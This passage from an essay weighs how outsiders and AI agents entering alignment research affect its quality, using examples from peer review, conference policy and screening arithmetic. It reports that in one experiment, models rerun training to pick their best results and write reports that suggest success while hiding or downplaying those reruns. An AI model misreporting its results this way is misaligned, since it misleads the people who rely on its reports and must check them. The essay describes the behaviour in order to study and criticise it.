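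This is the closest thing to a comparison of newcomers and specialists, but it is rough. Papers without a reviewer among their authors can come from students, established scientists in other fields, or people who submitted something an AI model wrote for them. About 40% of these papers had an author who submitted more than one of them. The organizers say many clearly contained poor or AI-generated work and many others were excellent. A physicist who has spent a year learning the subject might do much better than this group's average.

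### How soon errors come to light

Outsiders forecast COVID-19 deaths well when they received a score every week. Researchers can get feedback nearly as fast in some areas of alignment. If a team reports that its training method stops a model from giving dangerous instructions, anyone with access to the model can spend an afternoon trying to make it give them.

Other claims concern systems that nobody has built yet. UK AISI warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on more capable ones. DeGrave and colleagues were able to expose a similar weakness in the chest-scan models because they could test them on images from other hospitals. An alignment researcher may not find out whether a method works on a much more capable model until someone builds that model, and by then a failure could do real damage.

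Slow correction is bad for specialists too. It puts outsiders at a greater disadvantage only if specialists have some other way to notice mistakes, such as the sense of when to be cautious that Levy and Varley describe. In a young field, even specialists may have had too few clear failures to develop that sense. Outsiders are probably safest beginning with claims they can test now.

### Time to learn

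Newcomers to alignment can usually take longer to learn the subject than people who wrote about COVID-19 in early 2020, and Xiang and colleagues' results for doctoral students suggest that the extra time helps. A newcomer who spends two years with specialists is in a better position than most outsiders who wrote about COVID-19.

A shortage of teachers reduces this advantage. MATS has about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows, an excellent ratio, but it turned away about 2,080 other applicants, and the field as a whole is short of senior researchers who can supervise. The advantage is also smaller because AI companies replace their best models several times a year, so the subject changes while people are learning it. People who expect AI systems to take over AI research soon may also feel that they can't spend two years preparing, and may hurry for much the same reason people did in 2020.

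Poor data should be less of an excuse in alignment research than it was in COVID-19 research. Researchers can download many AI models and repeat an experiment as often as they can afford, whereas nobody could go back and collect better case counts for March 2020. If newcomers publish results that don't replicate, inexperience or haste is a more likely reason than poor data.

### AI agents as entrants

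Some of the newest entrants are AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent can write code and run experiments in almost any branch of AI research, so it resembles an outsider with strong technical skills and no experience of the field. Two tests in 2026 examined how well agents do AI research in general, and alignment researchers use many of the same methods.

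In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two then-unpublished papers by other researchers. They gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 for model use and separate funds for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers, gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

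The agents did all the engineering without help. Their first ideas were close to those of the original researchers, but they rejected these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both stopped with more than half of the money for the model unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times. These reviewers never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

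These are failures of judgment more than of technical skill. The agents could run an experiment but did not recognize when its data were too weak to settle the question. Otazu's BCG preprint had the same fault. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The sample was only two papers, although repeating one task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures. In an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add that they were already known for a particular position in the debate on whether AI will soon improve itself, which could have affected how they ran the study. They recruited some collaborators who disagreed with them.

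The other test had a numerical target, so it left less room for reviewers' tastes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and asked them to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method was slow, and adjusting for training time reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement.

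Both models nevertheless wrote reports that suggested success. They had rerun nearly identical training several times and used the best results. Scores vary by chance between runs, so this makes a useless method look good. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the method's true score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports also gave little credit to the earlier work their methods relied on.

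Human researchers do this too, as Gorman's example of a survey with more than 500 analyses shows. But an agent can produce such reports cheaply and in large numbers, and Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check each one carefully. Newer models may soon do better. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and GPT-6 Astra came closer to the human result, though its training data probably included the human paper. Agents have already beaten human experts at some research tasks that a computer can score, but much of alignment research can't be scored this way.

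### Total and average quality

Even if outsiders' papers are worse on average, the field may gain from them, because readers can ignore bad papers and use good ones. How much it gains depends on how well readers can tell them apart.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 specialists write one paper each and 20% of the papers are good. Then 900 outsiders join and write one paper each, of which 8% are good. The outsiders add 72 good papers, so the total rises from 20 to 92, while the share of good papers falls from 20% to 9.2%.

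Suppose the field's readers can check 200 papers carefully. Before the outsiders came, these readers could check all 100 papers and find all 20 good ones. Afterwards, if they pick 200 of the 1,000 papers at random, they will find about 18, slightly fewer than before, even though the field has more than four times as many good papers. If they could check only 100 papers, the number they found would drop from 20 to about 9.

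Readers can do better with very little information. If they read all the specialists' papers first and then 100 of the outsiders', they will find 20 + 8 = 28 good papers, more than before anyone joined. But this leaves 64 of the outsiders' good papers unread. A quick screening of every paper would help more, even if it were often wrong. If it passed 80% of the good papers and 20% of the others, about 74 good papers and 182 others would get through. Readers who then read 200 of these carefully would find about 58 good ones.

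Agents could overwhelm the same screening. The last row of the table adds 9,000 papers by agents, of which 1% are good.

| Papers | Good papers | Share good | Found by 200 random readings | Found by 200 readings after screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 by specialists | 20 | 20% | 20 (all papers read) | 20 (no screening needed) |
| 900 more by outsiders | 92 | 9.2% | 18 | 58 |
| 9,000 more by agents | 182 | 1.8% | 4 | 14 |

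The agents double the number of good papers, but readers who use the screening find only 14 of them, fewer than when there were only specialists. The screening would also take ten times as much work. The example assumes that the screening stays equally accurate, which is optimistic if agents write convincing reports of methods that don't work.

Peer review is under strain. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a meeting for one branch of safety research, received 143 submissions in 2024 and 801 in 2026. Peer review was unreliable even before this growth. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the NeurIPS conference had two separate committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of those accepted.

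The example leaves out the harm that bad papers do when people believe them. For instance, a company that relied on a faulty safety method could release a dangerous system. The example also leaves out any benefit to the newcomers, some of whom will learn from a poor first paper and write a better second one.

### The STOC 2027 rules

Conferences have begun to change their rules to protect reviewers' time. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools now help people solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The organizers feared a flood of AI-assisted papers from people unfamiliar with the field's standards. They also cited ICLR, where submissions had risen from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

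For 2027, STOC limits each author to five submissions. Authors must give their names and let the conference post their papers publicly, which the organizers hope will discourage unfinished work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

Every submission also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work on camera. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The rule is harsh on good mathematicians who speak badly, but it tests fairly directly whether someone understands the subject, and an outsider who has learned it can pass without any record in the field.

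The limit of five will do little about a large number of newcomers who submit one paper each. STOC listed 1,665 submissions for 2027, slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that its organizers had thought reasonable to expect. There might have been many more without the rules, but nobody can check that. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if divided evenly, so watching them would take less time than reading the proofs. However, showing authors' names could work against outsiders, because reviewers short of time may trust people they have heard of.

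ICLR has kept authors' names hidden during review and limited newcomers directly. For 2027, an author may submit up to 20 papers, but only one of them may have no author qualified to review for the conference. A physicist with two good papers on alignment would have to hold one back or find a qualified co-author. That could encourage the mixed teams that Ballantyne and Dunning wanted, but the organizers worry that some specialists will agree to be listed as authors on papers they did not work on.
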